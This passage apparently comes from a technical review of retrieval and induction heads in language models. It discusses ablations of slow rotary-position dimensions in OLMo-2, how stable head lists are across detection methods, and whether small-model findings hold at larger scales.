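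Bayram set some of these numbers to zero in 30 retrieval heads of OLMo-2. Zeroing the 16 slowest of 128 numbers lowered accuracy from 100% to 88.5%, and zeroing the 32 slowest lowered it to 17.5%. Zeroing 32 random numbers left it at 98%. Zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers had no effect. The slow numbers also mattered in the other four models tested, once the intervention covered enough heads.

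Bayram interprets the slow pairs as carrying information about long-range position, but the formula suggests a different reading. With OLMo-2's values (θ = 500,000 and *d* = 128), the 16 slowest numbers form pairs 56 to 63, and even the fastest of these pairs turns by only about 2.4 degrees over 4,096 tokens. These pairs can therefore hardly register distance, but they can compare the content of two tokens in the same way however far apart they are, which the matching step of induction requires.

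### How stable the list of heads is

The list of retrieval heads depends on the detection method. Bayram made one list of heads that attend to the passphrase just before the model starts its answer, and another of heads that attend to it while the model writes the answer. The two lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 in OLMo-2 and 0.22 in Qwen2.5. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that a score based on exact copying can miss heads that help a model paraphrase.

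The active heads also change from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that 238 of Llama-3.1-8B's heads met the copying criterion at some point, but an average of only 13 met it at any one token. Removing the heads that were active at each step harmed performance more than removing the same number from a fixed list.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list misses most of the activity, because its overlap with the momentary heads was only 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. The overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. Thirteen heads and a list of twenty cannot overlap by more than 0.65, even if the list contains all thirteen. If the averages describe a typical token, Llama's figure of 0.35 means that about nine of the thirteen were on the list. The fixed list would then capture most of the active heads but miss some that matter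 at particular moments.

### Which small-model findings have reached larger models

The most widely tested finding is that a small share of heads does much of the retrieving and that random heads cannot replace them. With the reservations above, this holds in models from 51 million to at least 9 billion parameters. The previous-token ablations support the two-step account of induction at 1 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues' activation swaps support it at 4 billion.

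Xu's effective rank carries over less well to larger models. In models of 124 to 410 million parameters, at least 90% of the 30 top-ranked heads had a recognisable attention pattern. In the 1-billion-parameter models, general-purpose heads in the first two layers dominate the ranking, so selection depends on the attention screen. In the name–city test, that screen selected heads that did harm.

Evidence on when these heads form during training is mixed. Xu found induction heads within the first 2% of training. Bayram found about 100 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 during the first 2 trillion tokens, roughly half of the period examined, after which the count rose to between 300 and 449. Bayram's count for the finished model is only about 87, either because the prompts differed or because the number fell again. Later training seems to preserve existing heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models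 for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that one 0.6-billion-parameter design had an average of four retrieval heads after pretraining and seven after further training, including all of the original ones.

Those averages cover three runs per design, which is rare at this size. Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE are single runs, so the differences between them could come from the seed as much as from the architecture or the data. Nobody in this literature has trained several billion-parameter models from different seeds and compared their retrieval circuits by ablation. Nor has anyone tested models of that size for the first-layer shortcut in Xu's seed-42 model or the late loss of accuracy on longer gaps. The passphrase tests cannot reveal such a shortcut, because each prompt contains only one passphrase.
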